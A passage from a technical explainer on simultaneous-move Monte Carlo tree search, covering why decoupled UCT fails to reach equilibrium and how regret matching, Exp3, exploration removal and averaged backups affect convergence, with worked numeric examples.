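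| **Paper** | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 55 | 50 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock with probability 1/16, paper with probability 10/16 and scissors with probability 5/16. Against that strategy, each of the three actions earns 50 points on average.

Shafiei and colleagues ran decoupled UCT with C = 100 for both players and describe a run in which the players fell into a cycle, choosing each action a third of the time. Shafiei Khadem traces a similar run with C = 40 step by step. In the first nine iterations, the players try each of the nine joint actions once. Because the game is symmetric, both players then have the same statistics, and they make the same choice in every later iteration. The table shows some of these later steps.

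| Completed iterations | Mean for rock, paper, scissors | Visits | Score with bonus | Both choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 58.3, 56.7, 35.0 | 3, 3, 3 | 92.6, 90.9, 69.2 | Rock |
| 10 | 56.3, 56.7, 35.0 | 4, 3, 3 | 86.6, 91.7, 70.0 | Paper |
| 11 | 56.3, 55.0, 35.0 | 4, 4, 3 | 87.2, 86.0, 70.8 | Rock |
| 23 | 52.5, 52.0, 35.0 | 10, 10, 3 | 74.9, 74.4, 75.9 | Scissors |

Two identical moves always score 50 points. Rock and paper started with means above 50, so each further visit to either one lowers its mean towards 50. Scissors started below 50, and its mean rises once its bonus is large enough for the players to choose it. As the means converge, the bonus evens out the visits, and each move's frequency approaches 1/3.

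Each player earns 50 points in every round of the cycle, which is the value of the game, and their statistics show no mistake. But always choosing rock against the same sequence of moves would average 58.33 points, so each player has a regret of 8.33 points per round.

The players miss this because Q(a) averages only the rounds in which they chose a. In the cycle, nearly all the evidence about rock comes from rounds when the opponent also played rock. The four sampled rounds of the 2×2 game in the first section show the same problem. The row player chose Top twice, both times against Right, so the recorded mean for Top is −1. Over all four rounds, Top would have averaged −0.25. Regret counts every round, including those in which the player chose another action.

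The problem also occurs when the players are not identical. Shafiei and colleagues gave the first player C = 100 and the second C = 50. After about a million iterations, the first player's frequencies for rock, paper and scissors were 0.07, 0.12 and 0.81, and the second player's were 0.03, 0.46 and 0.51. Always choosing rock would average 87.5 points against the first player's frequencies, but the second player hardly ever chose it. The second player's bonus for rock was only about one point by then, so rock's recorded mean must have been close to the means of the other actions. That is possible only if the two players' choices were strongly correlated.

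In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, the visit counts do reach the equilibrium of 1/3 each, but this can be a coincidence. Shafiei Khadem found runs in which the players repeatedly made identical moves and still reached the equilibrium, because the bonus spread their visits evenly and the equilibrium of this game happens to be an even spread.

### What random tie-breaking repairs

Bošanský and colleagues traced part of the trouble to ties. In their 2×2 example, the row player's payoffs are 0 and 1 in the first row and −1 and 0 in the second, so each player's first action is better whatever the other does. If the program always breaks ties in favour of the first action listed, both players choose their first action, then both choose their second, and so on. The payoff is 0 every round, so neither player finds out that one action is better. If the program breaks ties at random, the players soon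 choose different actions in the same round and find the equilibrium.

Random tie-breaking, which takes one line of code, also helped in the biased version of rock, paper, scissors. Bošanský and colleagues ran UCT for 100 million iterations and treated scores less than 0.01 apart as tied. The exploitability of the result (here the sum for both players) was between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on C, without random tie-breaking, and between 0.01 and 0.05 with it. A typical implementation would therefore do less badly in this game than the 2009 result suggests. But the exploitability did not go to zero, and in some other games the strategies came close to equilibrium and then oscillated.

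Random tie-breaking also does not give UCB a guarantee against every opponent. In matching pennies, the row player earns 1 if both coins show the same side and 0 otherwise. An opponent who keeps a copy of the row player's statistics can predict the next choice whenever there is no tie, and show the other side. If ties are rare, the row player earns almost nothing. The better of always choosing heads and always choosing tails would have earned an average of at least half a point per round, because the opponent must have shown one side at least half the time. So UCB is not Hannan consistent. Its logarithmic bound applies to slot machines with fixed odds, not to an opponent who is also learning.

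### Optimism and randomness are not the deciding features

The bonus treats untested actions as better than they have so far appeared. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) shows that this optimism can be harmless, so the bonus may not be the cause of the failure. In the paper's method, the player keeps a mean and a bonus for every joint action, not just for each of its own actions. In each round, the player fills a matrix with these optimistic estimates, solves it as a matrix game and plays the resulting mixed strategy.

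With m actions for one player and k for the other, the total payoff over T rounds falls short of T times the value of the game by at most an amount proportional to √(mkT), apart from logarithmic factors, against any opponent. The method works because the payoff for a pair of actions, such as Top against Left, is fixed, whereas the payoff for Top alone depends on what the opponent does. It needs a larger table and has to solve a linear program in every round. The proof assumes that the payoff matrix never changes, but the matrix at a node can change while the program is still exploring that node's subtree.

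Random choice is not enough by itself either. Thompson sampling draws one payoff matrix at random from those that fit the evidence and plays the best strategy for it. O'Donoghue and colleagues construct a 2×2 game with one uncertain payoff, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The opponent knows that it is 1 and always plays the row that avoids it, so the learner never discovers its value. In half of the rounds, the learner samples the wrong matrix and chooses between its two actions with equal probability. It loses a point whenever it then picks the bad action, so its average loss stays at 1/4 of a point per round.

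The guarantee for the optimistic matrix rule is relative to the value of the game, which is a weaker standard than external regret. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends the guarantee to two players who both use the rule, and shows that the total distance between their expected payoffs and the value grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Such a result does not establish that the average strategies are an equilibrium. In the UCT cycle, for example, the distance is zero in every round, yet the frequencies of 1/3 are exploitable.

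### Exp3 and its relation to regret matching

Exp3, the "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is a rule that uses estimated payoffs and does have a regret guarantee. The player keeps an estimate G(a) of the total payoff that each action would have earned over all past rounds, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The probability of action a is

x(a) = (1 − γ) e^(ηG(a)) / Σ e^(ηG(b)) + γ/|A|.

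The sum runs over the player's |A| actions. The learning rate η controls how strongly the player favours actions with high totals, and γ is the share of rounds in which the player explores uniformly at random. Bošanský and colleagues set η = γ/|A|.

After each round, the player adds the chosen action's payoff, divided by the probability of choosing it, to that action's total, G(a). For example, if an action with probability 1/4 pays 0.5, its total rises by 2. The player chooses that action in only one round out of four on average, so the expected increase per round is 0.5, the same as if the player had seen the action's payoff every time. G(a) therefore estimates what the action would have earned in all rounds, which avoids the error UCB makes by relying only on payoffs from the rounds in which it chose the action.

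According to Kovařík and Lisý, Exp3 with exploration rate γ is γ-Hannan consistent. When the player sees only the payoff of the chosen action, regret matching needs similar exploration, which makes it approximately Hannan consistent too. The link between low regret and equilibrium also holds when players learn the payoffs only by sampling them, according to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025). Bošanský and colleagues found that Exp3 and regret matching both reached strategies with low exploitability in the biased game, and that regret matching did so slightly faster.

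Exp3 looks like a value-based rule because its formula contains estimated payoffs and no regrets. But the regret of an action is its total payoff minus the total S that the player actually obtained, and S is the same for every action. With a fixed learning rate,

e^(η(G(a) − S)) = e^(−ηS) e^(ηG(a)).

The factor e^(−ηS) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Exponential weights therefore give the same probabilities whether the player applies them to payoffs or to regrets. Programmers use the same fact to avoid numerical overflow. Lisý and colleagues, for example, subtract the largest total from every total before taking exponentials.

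In the four sampled rounds, the totals for Top and Bottom were −1 and 2, and the regrets were 1 and 4. The difference between the actions is 3 whether we use totals or regrets. With η = 1/2 and no exploration, exponential weights make Bottom e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as Top, so Top has a probability of 0.18.

The same substitution would change the probabilities in regret matching. With regrets of 1 and 4, the player chooses Top with probability 0.2. If the player used total payoffs instead, the −1 for Top would count as zero and the player would always choose Bottom. Adding 3 points to every payoff would then change the totals to 11 and 14 and raise the probability of Top to 0.44, although the game would be strategically the same. Subtracting the payoff obtained matters because regret matching replaces negative numbers with zero and chooses actions in proportion to the rest. The proof of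 convergence also depends on this subtraction, because the cross term doesn't vanish without it.

Using regrets does not guarantee success either. A player who always takes the action with the highest regret makes the same choices as one who always takes the action with the highest total payoff, because subtracting S from every total leaves their order unchanged. The previous section described a sequence of payoffs on which that player does badly. Exp3 and regret matching use different formulas to spread probability over several actions, and both keep regret low against any opponent. UCB has no such guarantee, which is the reason Becker and Sunberg give for using regret matching at the nodes of their search tree. The same reason would justify Exp3 equally well.

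### Where value-based selection is enough

Decoupled UCT is simple and needs little memory. If both players have 13 actions, a node stores means and counts for 26 actions, whereas a table of joint actions has 169 cells. The usual tree-search form of regret matching requires such a table, although Bošanský and colleagues note that a program can keep the table's averages in the child nodes. The time per update grows linearly with the number of actions for both UCT and regret matching, and quadratically for the numerically stable form of Exp3.

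UCT also has a good record in practice. CadiaPlayer, which used a separate UCB rule for each player, was the top-ranked program in the general game-playing competition from 2007 to 2009 and in 2012. In that competition, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before they play it.

One likely reason is that many simultaneous-move games rarely require a mixed strategy. In Oshi-Zumo, players bid coins to push a wrestler towards the opponent's side. With ten coins each, the equilibrium that Bošanský and colleagues computed randomises in only 30 of about 258,000 states. In Tron, each player leaves a wall behind and tries not to crash. On a board of 5 by 6 squares, the equilibrium randomises in 462 of about 354,000 states. In all other states of these two games, a program loses nothing by always choosing the same good action.

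Choosing the action with the best estimated value works much less well in other games. In randomly generated games with four actions per player and five rounds, players at equilibrium randomise in about 70 per cent of the states. Even a few such states can matter if they come at critical moments. In Tron they occur mostly in the middle of the game, when the players meet near the centre and compete for the remaining space.

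## Tracking regret over joint actions in the search tree

In states that require a mixed strategy, a program can select actions with regret matching instead of UCB. According to Bošanský and colleagues, *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel* introduced the first search of this kind. Regret matching is harder to apply in a tree than in the matrix games above, where the players knew the whole payoff table and could look up after each round what every other action would have earned.

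A simulation uses only one joint action at each node and returns one payoff. Suppose player 1 chooses action 1, player 2 chooses action 2, and the simulation returns 0.1. Player 1's regret for not choosing action 2 depends on the payoff when both players choose action 2, but the simulation did not try that joint action.

The program can keep a table of each joint action's average result and look up the missing payoff there. Alternatively, each player can use only the payoff they received and correct it for the probability of the action they chose. Both methods fit into SM-MCTS and differ only in how they update the regrets.

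### One iteration of the search

Each node stores a table with the number of simulations that have used each joint action and the sum of their payoffs. For each player, the node also stores a cumulative regret for every action and a running sum of the strategies used. In this section, payoffs are those of player 1 and lie between 0 and 1, and player 2 receives one minus player 1's payoff.

An iteration starts at the root and repeats these steps at each node on its way down:

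1. Each player's regrets determine a strategy x by the regret-matching formula, or the uniform strategy if no regret is positive.
2. Each player draws an action without access to the other's draw. With probability γ, the exploration rate, the player draws uniformly from all their actions. Otherwise the player draws from x. Action a therefore has probability (1 − γ)x(a) + γ/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.
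3. The joint action leads to a child node. If a chance event comes first, such as turning up the next prize in Goofspiel, the program draws its outcome at random.

Expansion and the rollout work as in ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The program then carries the payoff u back up the path. At each node, it adds u to the total for the joint action used there and adds 1 to that joint action's count. It also adds each player's x to that player's strategy sum and updates the regrets.

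Becker and Sunberg replace the rollout with a neural network's estimate of the state's value. Their search also passes a node's average result up to its parent instead of the latest one, which matters for convergence in the whole tree.

### Why the players explore

Regret matching gives no probability to an action without positive regret. This is harmless when the player knows the payoffs, because the regret for an unused action is still updated correctly. But in a search, a few unlucky simulations can make a good action look bad. If the player then stops choosing it, the program gets no new results to correct the mistake.

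Exploration means that every joint action continues to be sampled, though some only rarely. With 13 actions per player and γ = 0.1, each player chooses each action with probability at least 1/130. A joint action that requires both players to explore is sampled about once in 16,900 visits to the node.

Exploring at a constant rate γ can also add as much as γ to a player's average regret, however long the search runs. Kovařík and Lisý show that the player can avoid this by exploring with probability 1/√t on visit t. The players still try every joint action infinitely often, so the guarantee holds in the limit. But they explore at the same time only about ten times in the first 10,000 visits, far too few to cover 169 pairs.

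### The joint-action table

Let M(a, b) be the mean payoff of the earlier simulations in which player 1 chose a and player 2 chose b. When the players choose (a, b) and the simulation returns u, player 1's regret for each other action a′ changes by

M(a′, b) − u.

Player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be low, so the regret for each other action b′ changes by

u − M(a, b′).

The regrets for the two chosen actions stay the same, because replacing an action with itself would gain nothing.

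Suppose a node has these means:

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 1** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Player 1: action 2** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The players choose the pair (1, 2), and the simulation returns 0.1. Player 1's action 2 has averaged 0.7 against player 2's action 2, so player 1's regret for action 2 rises by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Player 2 received 0.9 and could have expected 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from action 1, so player 2's regret for action 1 falls by 0.5.

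The next table shows the full update if player 1 had regrets of 2 and 1, player 2 had regrets of 1 and 3, and γ is 0.1.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regrets before | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Strategy x | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Probabilities with exploration | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.275, 0.725) |
| Change in regrets | (0, +0.6) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Regrets afterwards | (2, 1.6) | (0.5, 3) |
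| Next strategy | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.143, 0.857) |

The update uses the new result, 0.1, as the payoff obtained, not the chosen pair's earlier mean of 0.2. The search then includes the new result in that mean. If the pair had four earlier simulations, for example, its mean falls from 0.2 to 0.18.

The regret update formula in the 2013 paper by Lisý and colleagues needs a correction before it is implemented. It uses the stored sum of payoffs for the alternative pair instead of the mean. If ten simulations had produced the mean of 0.7 in the example, the sum would be 7 and player 1's regret would rise by 6.9 instead of 0.6. The error would also grow with every visit to that cell. The formula in the 2016 paper by Bošanský and colleagues, which shares three authors with the 2013 paper, divides the sum by the number of visits.

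*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) also uses the mean. In its games, a team of pursuers tries to catch evaders before the evaders reach an exit, and each team is treated as one player. The pseudocode calls the results "counterfactual regrets", although in CFR these are also weighted by the probability that the opponent and chance lead to the node.

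The table needs an entry for each joint action before the players can use it. The algorithm by Lisý and colleagues tries every joint action once at each node before the regrets start to guide selection. With 13 actions per player, this takes 169 simulations per node. Kumar and colleagues instead give every joint action a starting estimate, which they count as one visit. They calculate this estimate from exact solutions to smaller games, with one or two pursuers and one evader.

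### Regret from a player's own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2001), show that a modified form of regret matching can work without such a table. Each player knows only their own available actions and the payoffs they have received, not the rules that determine those payoffs or even the number of other players. If all players follow this procedure, the observed frequencies of joint actions still approach the set of correlated equilibria.

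Kovařík and Lisý describe a version of regret matching for tree search that keeps one regret per action. Suppose a player chooses an action with probability p, which includes exploration, and receives the payoff r. The player subtracts r from the regret of every action, then adds r/p to the regret of the chosen action. As in Exp3, dividing by p compensates for the rounds in which the player chose another action.

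In the example, player 1 chose action 1 with probability 0.65 and received 0.1. Player 1's regret for action 1 rises by 0.1/0.65 − 0.1 = 0.054, and the regret for action 2 falls by 0.1. Player 2 chose action 2 with probability 0.725 and received 0.9, so player 2's regret for action 2 rises by 0.341 and the regret for action 1 falls by 0.9.

With the table, player 1's regret for action 2 went up by 0.6. Here it goes down, even though action 2 would probably have done much better, because player 1 has no information about action 2 in this round. The rounds when player 1 chooses action 2 correct this.

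The two methods agree on average. For example, if player 2 keeps choosing action 2 and the simulations return exactly the means in the table, 0.2 and 0.7, player 1's regret for action 2 changes as follows.

| Player 1 chooses | Probability | Change using the table | Change using own payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.65 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Action 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.7/0.35 − 0.7 = 1.3 |
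| Average | | 0.325 | 0.325 |

### Noise, bias and memory

The average change is the same, but the two possible changes are 0.5 apart with the table and 1.5 apart without it. The variance is therefore nine times as large when player 1 uses only their own payoffs.

The difference can be much greater for low-probability actions. At the minimum probability of 1/130, a payoff of 1 raises the regret for the chosen action by 129 in a single step. Exploration limits these jumps. Reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes fewer moves random but allows jumps ten times as large.

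Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the noise in the own-payoff method. If every payoff in the last table were 10 points higher, this method's changes would be −10.2 and 19.9 instead of −0.2 and 1.3, but their average would still be 0.325. The table method's changes would stay the same because it uses only differences between payoffs.

The table lowers variance but introduces bias, because its means can be out of date. Suppose player 2 played badly in the states below the pair (2, 2) during the first ten simulations, which produced the mean of 0.7, but has since improved, so the pair is now worth only 0.4. Each time the players choose (1, 2), player 1's regret for action 2 rises by 0.3 too much. This error eventually leads player 1 to choose action 2 more often, which adds new results to the mean, but it would take 50 new simulations averaging 0.4 to bring the mean down to 0.45.

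A mean that is too low can last longer, because it reduces the regret for a good action and the player may then choose that action only when exploring. The own-payoff method uses only the latest result in each update, so it has no old means to correct, and its estimate is unbiased for the players' current behavior further down the tree. With either method, the cumulative regrets still contain the effects of early mistakes.

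Both methods keep average regret low in the long run, apart from the regret that exploration adds. How quickly it falls is harder to guarantee when players see only the payoffs they receive. According to Kovařík and Lisý, the standard proof for this case shows that the average regret of regret matching goes to zero in the limit, but it gives an explicit bound after a finite number of rounds only for players who learn the payoffs of all their actions.

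With m actions for one player and n for the other, the table has m × n entries, while the own-payoff method needs only m + n regrets. The difference grows quickly when each player controls a team. On a square grid where each agent can stay still or move in one of four directions, three pursuers have 125 combinations of moves and two evaders have 25. The table would have 3,125 entries, while the own-payoff method would need 150 regrets. Kumar and colleagues keep the table but limit its size by considering only some of the moves. They select moves that are good in the smaller games already solved, then add some shortest-path moves and some random ones.

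In an ordinary SM-MCTS tree, the table's extra memory may matter less than it appears from these numbers, because the program can keep the means in the child nodes. The table's lower variance is then a good reason to use it. The own-payoff method is more useful when the program cannot observe the opponent's move or cannot store a separate result for every pair of moves.

### The strategy to play after the search

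When the search ends, each player at the root has a latest strategy, an average strategy and a count of how often they chose each action. The program should play the average strategy, which is the strategy sum divided by the number of visits.

The latest strategy can be very exploitable, as in a single matrix game. In a search, it can also depend heavily on one simulation. In the worked example, one result lowered player 2's probability of choosing action 1 from 0.25 to 0.143. After 1,000 visits, adding one more strategy to the average can change each probability by at most about 0.001.

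The action counts have the same limit as the average strategy but contain extra sampling noise. If a player chooses an action with probability 0.4 on each of 100 visits, the average strategy gives it exactly 0.4, while its count has a standard deviation of about 5.

### Removing exploration

The program explores to gather information, so it has no reason to make the same random moves in the real game. Bošanský and colleagues build their average for regret matching from the strategies x, before adding exploration, and Kumar and colleagues do the same. If the program has instead averaged the probabilities that include exploration, or counted the actions, it can subtract the random part afterwards:

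cleaned probability of a = (average probability of a − γ/|A|) / (1 − γ).

With two actions and γ = 0.2, for example, an average of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1, 0). Correcting action counts can give a small negative number if an action happens to be chosen less often than exploration alone would predict. Bošanský and colleagues, who apply the correction to Exp3, replace negative numbers with zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

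Kovařík and Lisý prove a better guarantee for the cleaned strategy in a matrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Their result applies when both players add exploration at rate γ to a Hannan consistent rule and leave the exploratory rounds out of that rule's statistics. In the limit, the exploitability of each player's average strategy is at most 2γ with exploration included and at most γ with it removed.

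Player 2's cleaned strategy is given by the frequencies of player 2's moves in the rounds where player 2 does not explore. Player 2 has no regret in these rounds in the limit, so player 1 earns at most the value of the game on average. Player 1's exploration can add at most γ to player 1's average regret, so no fixed action could have earned player 1 more than the value plus γ against the cleaned strategy. Including player 2's exploratory moves in the average can give player 1 up to another γ.

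The correction lowers the worst-case bound, but it can make the strategy worse in some games. In the 2×2 game from the earlier sections, each player's equilibrium strategy is (0.4, 0.6). The selection rules respond to the opponent's actual moves, including exploratory ones, so the averages that include exploration approach (0.4, 0.6). Subtracting exploration at γ = 0.2 changes this limit to (0.375, 0.625), which raises the row player's exploitability from 0 to 0.075.

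This happens because the players can compensate for exploration when the equilibrium gives every action enough probability. They cannot when an action should have zero probability, so removing exploration clearly helps in that case. If the equilibrium is uniform, removing exploration changes nothing.

Kovařík and Lisý ran SM-MCTS with Exp3 at γ = 0.2 and found a large benefit from removing exploration, so they recommend always removing it. With exploration removed, their searches often found an exact equilibrium in games with a pure-strategy equilibrium, even at γ = 0.4. In games that require a non-uniform mixed strategy, the remaining error increased with γ.

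Cleaning the root strategy by subtracting γ/|A| from its final probabilities does not remove all the effects of exploration from a tree search. The players also explore at the nodes below, so some of the payoffs that reach the root come from moves they would not otherwise have made. These payoffs have already influenced the regrets at the root.

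## When the whole search tree converges

In a single matrix game, if both players' average regret vanishes, their average strategies end up close to equilibrium. Every node of a search tree is a matrix game, but the same argument does not directly show that low regret at every node gives an equilibrium of the whole game. The argument assumes that a joint action always has the same expected payoff. In a tree, that payoff depends on how the players choose at the nodes below, where they are still learning.

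Convergence therefore depends on what a node passes up to its parent. Ordinary simultaneous-move Monte Carlo tree search (SM-MCTS) passes up the result of the latest simulation. A program can instead pass up the average of all the node's results so far, which usually slows learning a little but makes convergence much easier to prove.

### Passing averages up the tree

Lisý and colleagues proved that search with averages converges under two conditions. First, the selection rule must be ε-Hannan consistent, meaning that a player's average regret ends up at most ε against any opponent. With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret matching with a constant exploration rate γ satisfies this with ε = γ. Second, the players must keep trying every joint action at every node forever. Otherwise, play at a neglected node might never improve, and avoiding that node would continue to look right.

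Under both conditions, the average strategies come close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium from every state onwards. The remaining error is of order D²ε, where the tree's depth D is the largest number of rounds in which the players choose.

The proof works upwards from the last round. Let v be the value of a node there. Whatever player 2's frequencies are, some fixed action earns player 1 at least v against them. Player 1's average regret is at most ε, so player 1's average payoff is at least v − ε. The same reasoning for player 2 shows that player 1's average payoff is at most v + ε. A best response to player 2's frequencies would earn player 1 at most ε more than this average, and therefore at most v + 2ε.

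One round earlier, the players face a matrix whose entries are the averages from the nodes below. After enough simulations, each entry stays within about ε of its true value. Lisý and colleagues show that if the entries are off by at most cε, the node's average ends up within (c + 1)ε of its value, and a best response earns at most 2(c + 1)ε more than the value. Each level of the tree therefore adds ε to the error of the average.

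A player who deviates can gain something at every level, so the gains add up:

| Rounds left | Error of the node's average | Gain from deviating at this node | Gain from deviating here and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | 2ε | 2ε |
| 2 | 2ε | 4ε | 6ε |
| 3 | 3ε | 6ε | 12ε |
| d | dε | 2dε | d(d + 1)ε |

At the root, each player's average strategy is within D(D + 1)ε of the value of the game. Adding the two distances gives a 2D(D + 1)ε-equilibrium. The 2013 theorem states a smaller bound, 2D²ε, but its final sum ends with 2(D − 1)ε for the root instead of the 2Dε that the induction gives. Kovařík and Lisý use 2D(D + 1)ε in their later analysis.

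If the exploration rate falls as 1/√t instead of staying constant, ε is zero and the average strategies approach an exact equilibrium.

Building the tree gradually does not affect the theorem, which concerns the limit. In a finite game, the program eventually adds every node, and later results outweigh the statistics from the building phase. Chance events, such as the order of the prizes in Goofspiel, do not change the conclusion either.

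Kovařík and Lisý changed the algorithm slightly and called the new version SM-MCTS-A. In the 2013 version, each node averages the averages it receives, so the averaging compounds toward the root. In SM-MCTS-A, each node averages the actual results of the simulations that passed through it. Suppose a child node has returned 1, 0 and 0, and the next simulation returns 1. The parent updates its players' regrets with the child's new average, 0.5, but records the actual result, 1, and passes it up the tree. Kovařík and Lisý report that this version converges faster in practice.

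### A game in which nobody has regret

The same induction does not work for ordinary SM-MCTS. If a node requires a mixed strategy, its results keep varying no matter how well its players have learned, so the payoffs that reach the parent never settle near the true values. Kovařík and Lisý show that this can make the whole search fail.

In their example, player 1 first chooses between stopping, which pays 0, and continuing to a game of matching pennies, in which player 1 earns 1 if the coins match. In the equilibrium, player 1 always continues and both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. The value of the game is 1/2.

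Suppose instead that player 1 repeats a four-step pattern at the root: continue, stop, stop, continue. In matching pennies, the players repeat another four-step pattern, which advances only when they reach that node. The table shows eight simulations, after which both patterns start again.

| Simulation | Player 1 at the root | Coins (player 1, player 2) | Payoff | What continuing would have paid |
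|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue | Heads, heads | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stop | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Stop | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Continue | Heads, tails | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Continue | Tails, tails | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Stop | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Stop | – | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Continue | Tails, heads | 0 | 0 |

In simulation 2, player 1 stops. If player 1 had continued, the next pair of coins would have been heads and tails, for a payoff of 0. Nothing changes in matching pennies until player 1 continues, so the same pair is still next in simulations 3 and 4.

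Player 1 earns 2 points in eight simulations, an average of 1/4. According to the last column, continuing every time would also have earned 2 points, so player 1 has no regret at the root. The players also have no regret in matching pennies. Each player shows each side twice in the four visits, and would have won just as often by showing the same side every time.

The players' average strategies, however, are not an equilibrium. Player 1 stops half the time and earns 1/4 on average, but would earn 1/2 by always continuing against player 2's even mix of heads and tails.

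### Where the bias comes from

Matching pennies returns 1, 0, 1, 0, so its results average 1/2. Player 1's regret calculation gives them different weights. A result that is next in line counts as the payoff for continuing in every simulation until player 1 actually continues. Each 1 is next in line for one simulation and each 0 for three, so the weighted average is

(1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 3) = 1/4.

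Kovařík and Lisý call this payoff observation bias. It arises because player 1's timing at the root matches the sequence of results below. If player 1 tossed a coin to decide whether to continue, a 1 would be the next result for as long, on average, as a 0, and the bias would disappear.

SM-MCTS-A removes the problem because the average from matching pennies approaches 1/2. Continuing then appears to be worth about 1/2 every time, and a player who stops half the time has an average regret of about 1/4. A Hannan consistent rule must reduce this regret to zero, so player 1 must almost always continue. Counterfactual regret minimisation also avoids the problem, because it accounts for play in matching pennies even when player 1 stops.

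The joint-action table from the previous section would break this pattern too. The table's mean for continuing is about 1/2, so each time player 1 stops, the regret for continuing rises by about 1/2. With regret matching, player 1 would soon continue every time. This does not prove the table works in every game, since its means can be out of date in other ways.

### The artificial rule behind the proof

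A player who repeats a pattern no matter what the opponent does is not Hannan consistent, because an opponent who noticed the pattern could exploit it. Kovařík and Lisý complete the proof by constructing a rule that follows the pattern only as long as the other player does.

In matching pennies, the rule works as follows:

1. The player uses an ordinary ε-Hannan consistent rule for a fixed number of rounds.
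2. The player then switches to the pattern, but with probability ε shows the opposite side to check whether the other player is still following it.
3. If the estimated share of rounds in which the other player deviates threatens to exceed 2ε, the player goes back to the ordinary rule for a longer period before trying the pattern again.

Two players who use this rule will eventually follow the pattern permanently, except during the checks. Against anyone else, the ordinary rule keeps regret low. Player 1 uses a similar rule at the root but checks the payoffs instead of the opponent's moves. Each check there lasts two rounds so it does not disturb the match between the two patterns.

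This gives a rule with regret of order ε. Using versions with smaller and smaller ε for longer and longer periods brings the regret down to zero. The resulting rule is Hannan consistent and tries every joint action infinitely often, but in SM-MCTS its average strategies converge to a pair that is not even a 1/5-equilibrium.

Nobody would use such a rule in a real program. The theorem shows that Hannan consistency and exploration are not enough to prove that regret matching converges in ordinary SM-MCTS, but regret matching may still converge there.

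Summaries of this research often leave out the distinction. Becker and Sunberg, for example, write that Hannan consistency is "precisely the property" a selection rule needs for the search to converge. Hannan consistency is not sufficient in ordinary SM-MCTS, and when the search uses averages, the proof also requires exploration. Their algorithm uses both averages and exploration, and they state the full requirement later in the paper, so the mistake does not affect their convergence result.

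### When the latest results are enough

Kovařík and Lisý also give a condition, called ε-unbiased payoff observations, under which ordinary SM-MCTS converges. The condition compares two averages of the results that the node below returns for each joint action. The first average weights all results equally. The second weights each result by the number of rounds in which it was the next result to be returned and player 2 chose their part of the joint action. The selection rule meets the condition if, in every game and at every node, the two averages eventually differ by at most ε.

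In the counterexample, the averages are 1/2 and 1/4, so the artificial rule fails the test. Players who draw their actions independently from fixed mixed strategies pass it. Learning players are harder to analyse because their strategies depend on earlier results, so the results and their weights are not independent.

If an ε-Hannan consistent rule has ε-unbiased payoff observations and keeps exploring, its average strategies in SM-MCTS approach an equilibrium with an error of at most (12(2^D − 1) − 8D)ε. The proof again works upwards from the last round, but the errors now grow much faster. If the averages from the nodes below are within cε of the true values, the payoffs a player received are wrong by up to cε on average, and the payoffs the player missed are wrong by up to (c + 1)ε because of the possible bias. Adding the player's own regret of ε gives 2(c + 1)ε, so the error more than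 doubles at each level.

The table shows by how much ε is multiplied in each bound.

| Depth D | SM-MCTS-A | SM-MCTS with unbiased observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 332 |
| 10 | 220 | 12,196 |

With ε = 0.01 and five rounds, SM-MCTS-A is guaranteed to reach a 0.6-equilibrium. The corresponding bound for SM-MCTS is 3.32, which is meaningless when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

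Kovařík and Lisý could not prove that regret matching or Exp3 has unbiased payoff observations, though they suspect that both do. They also conjecture that SM-MCTS converges with any Hannan consistent rule that changes its strategies slowly enough, as Exp3 does, because slowly changing players cannot time their moves to match the results from lower in the tree.

### Testing for bias

In place of a proof, Kovařík and Lisý measured the difference between the two averages at the root of four types of game: Goofspiel, Oshi-Zumo, randomly generated games and Anti, in which stopping looks better at every step although continuing to the end gives the best payoff. The random games had three rounds and three actions per player, and the others had five rounds.

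For both regret matching and Exp3, the largest difference over all joint actions in 50 runs of up to 100 million iterations eventually approached zero in every game. More exploration generally made the bias smaller and shorter-lived.

The bias could still be large for a time, especially in Anti. Suppose a player rarely tries an action because its early results were low. Each low result then stays next in line for many rounds. When the players below discover better moves, the results improve and the player chooses the action more often, so each new, higher result is next in line only briefly. The low results therefore get too much weight until enough new ones arrive. With less exploration, the player takes longer to discover the better action, and the bias is worse.

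A longer test used Exp3 on Goofspiel with four cards and an exploration rate of 0.001. The difference easily fell below 0.001 for joint actions that both players chose for reasons other than exploration. For some of the rarer ones, it was still above 0.001 after a billion iterations, although the trend suggested that it would eventually fall below. Joint actions that both players choose only when exploring matter little. Player 2 chooses its part of each one in about 0.025% of rounds, so even a large bias there hardly changes player 1's total regret.

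These results make it plausible that regret matching converges in ordinary SM-MCTS. They cannot prove it, because the condition must hold in the limit for every game, and the tests cover only the root of a few small games.

### Averages and latest results in practice

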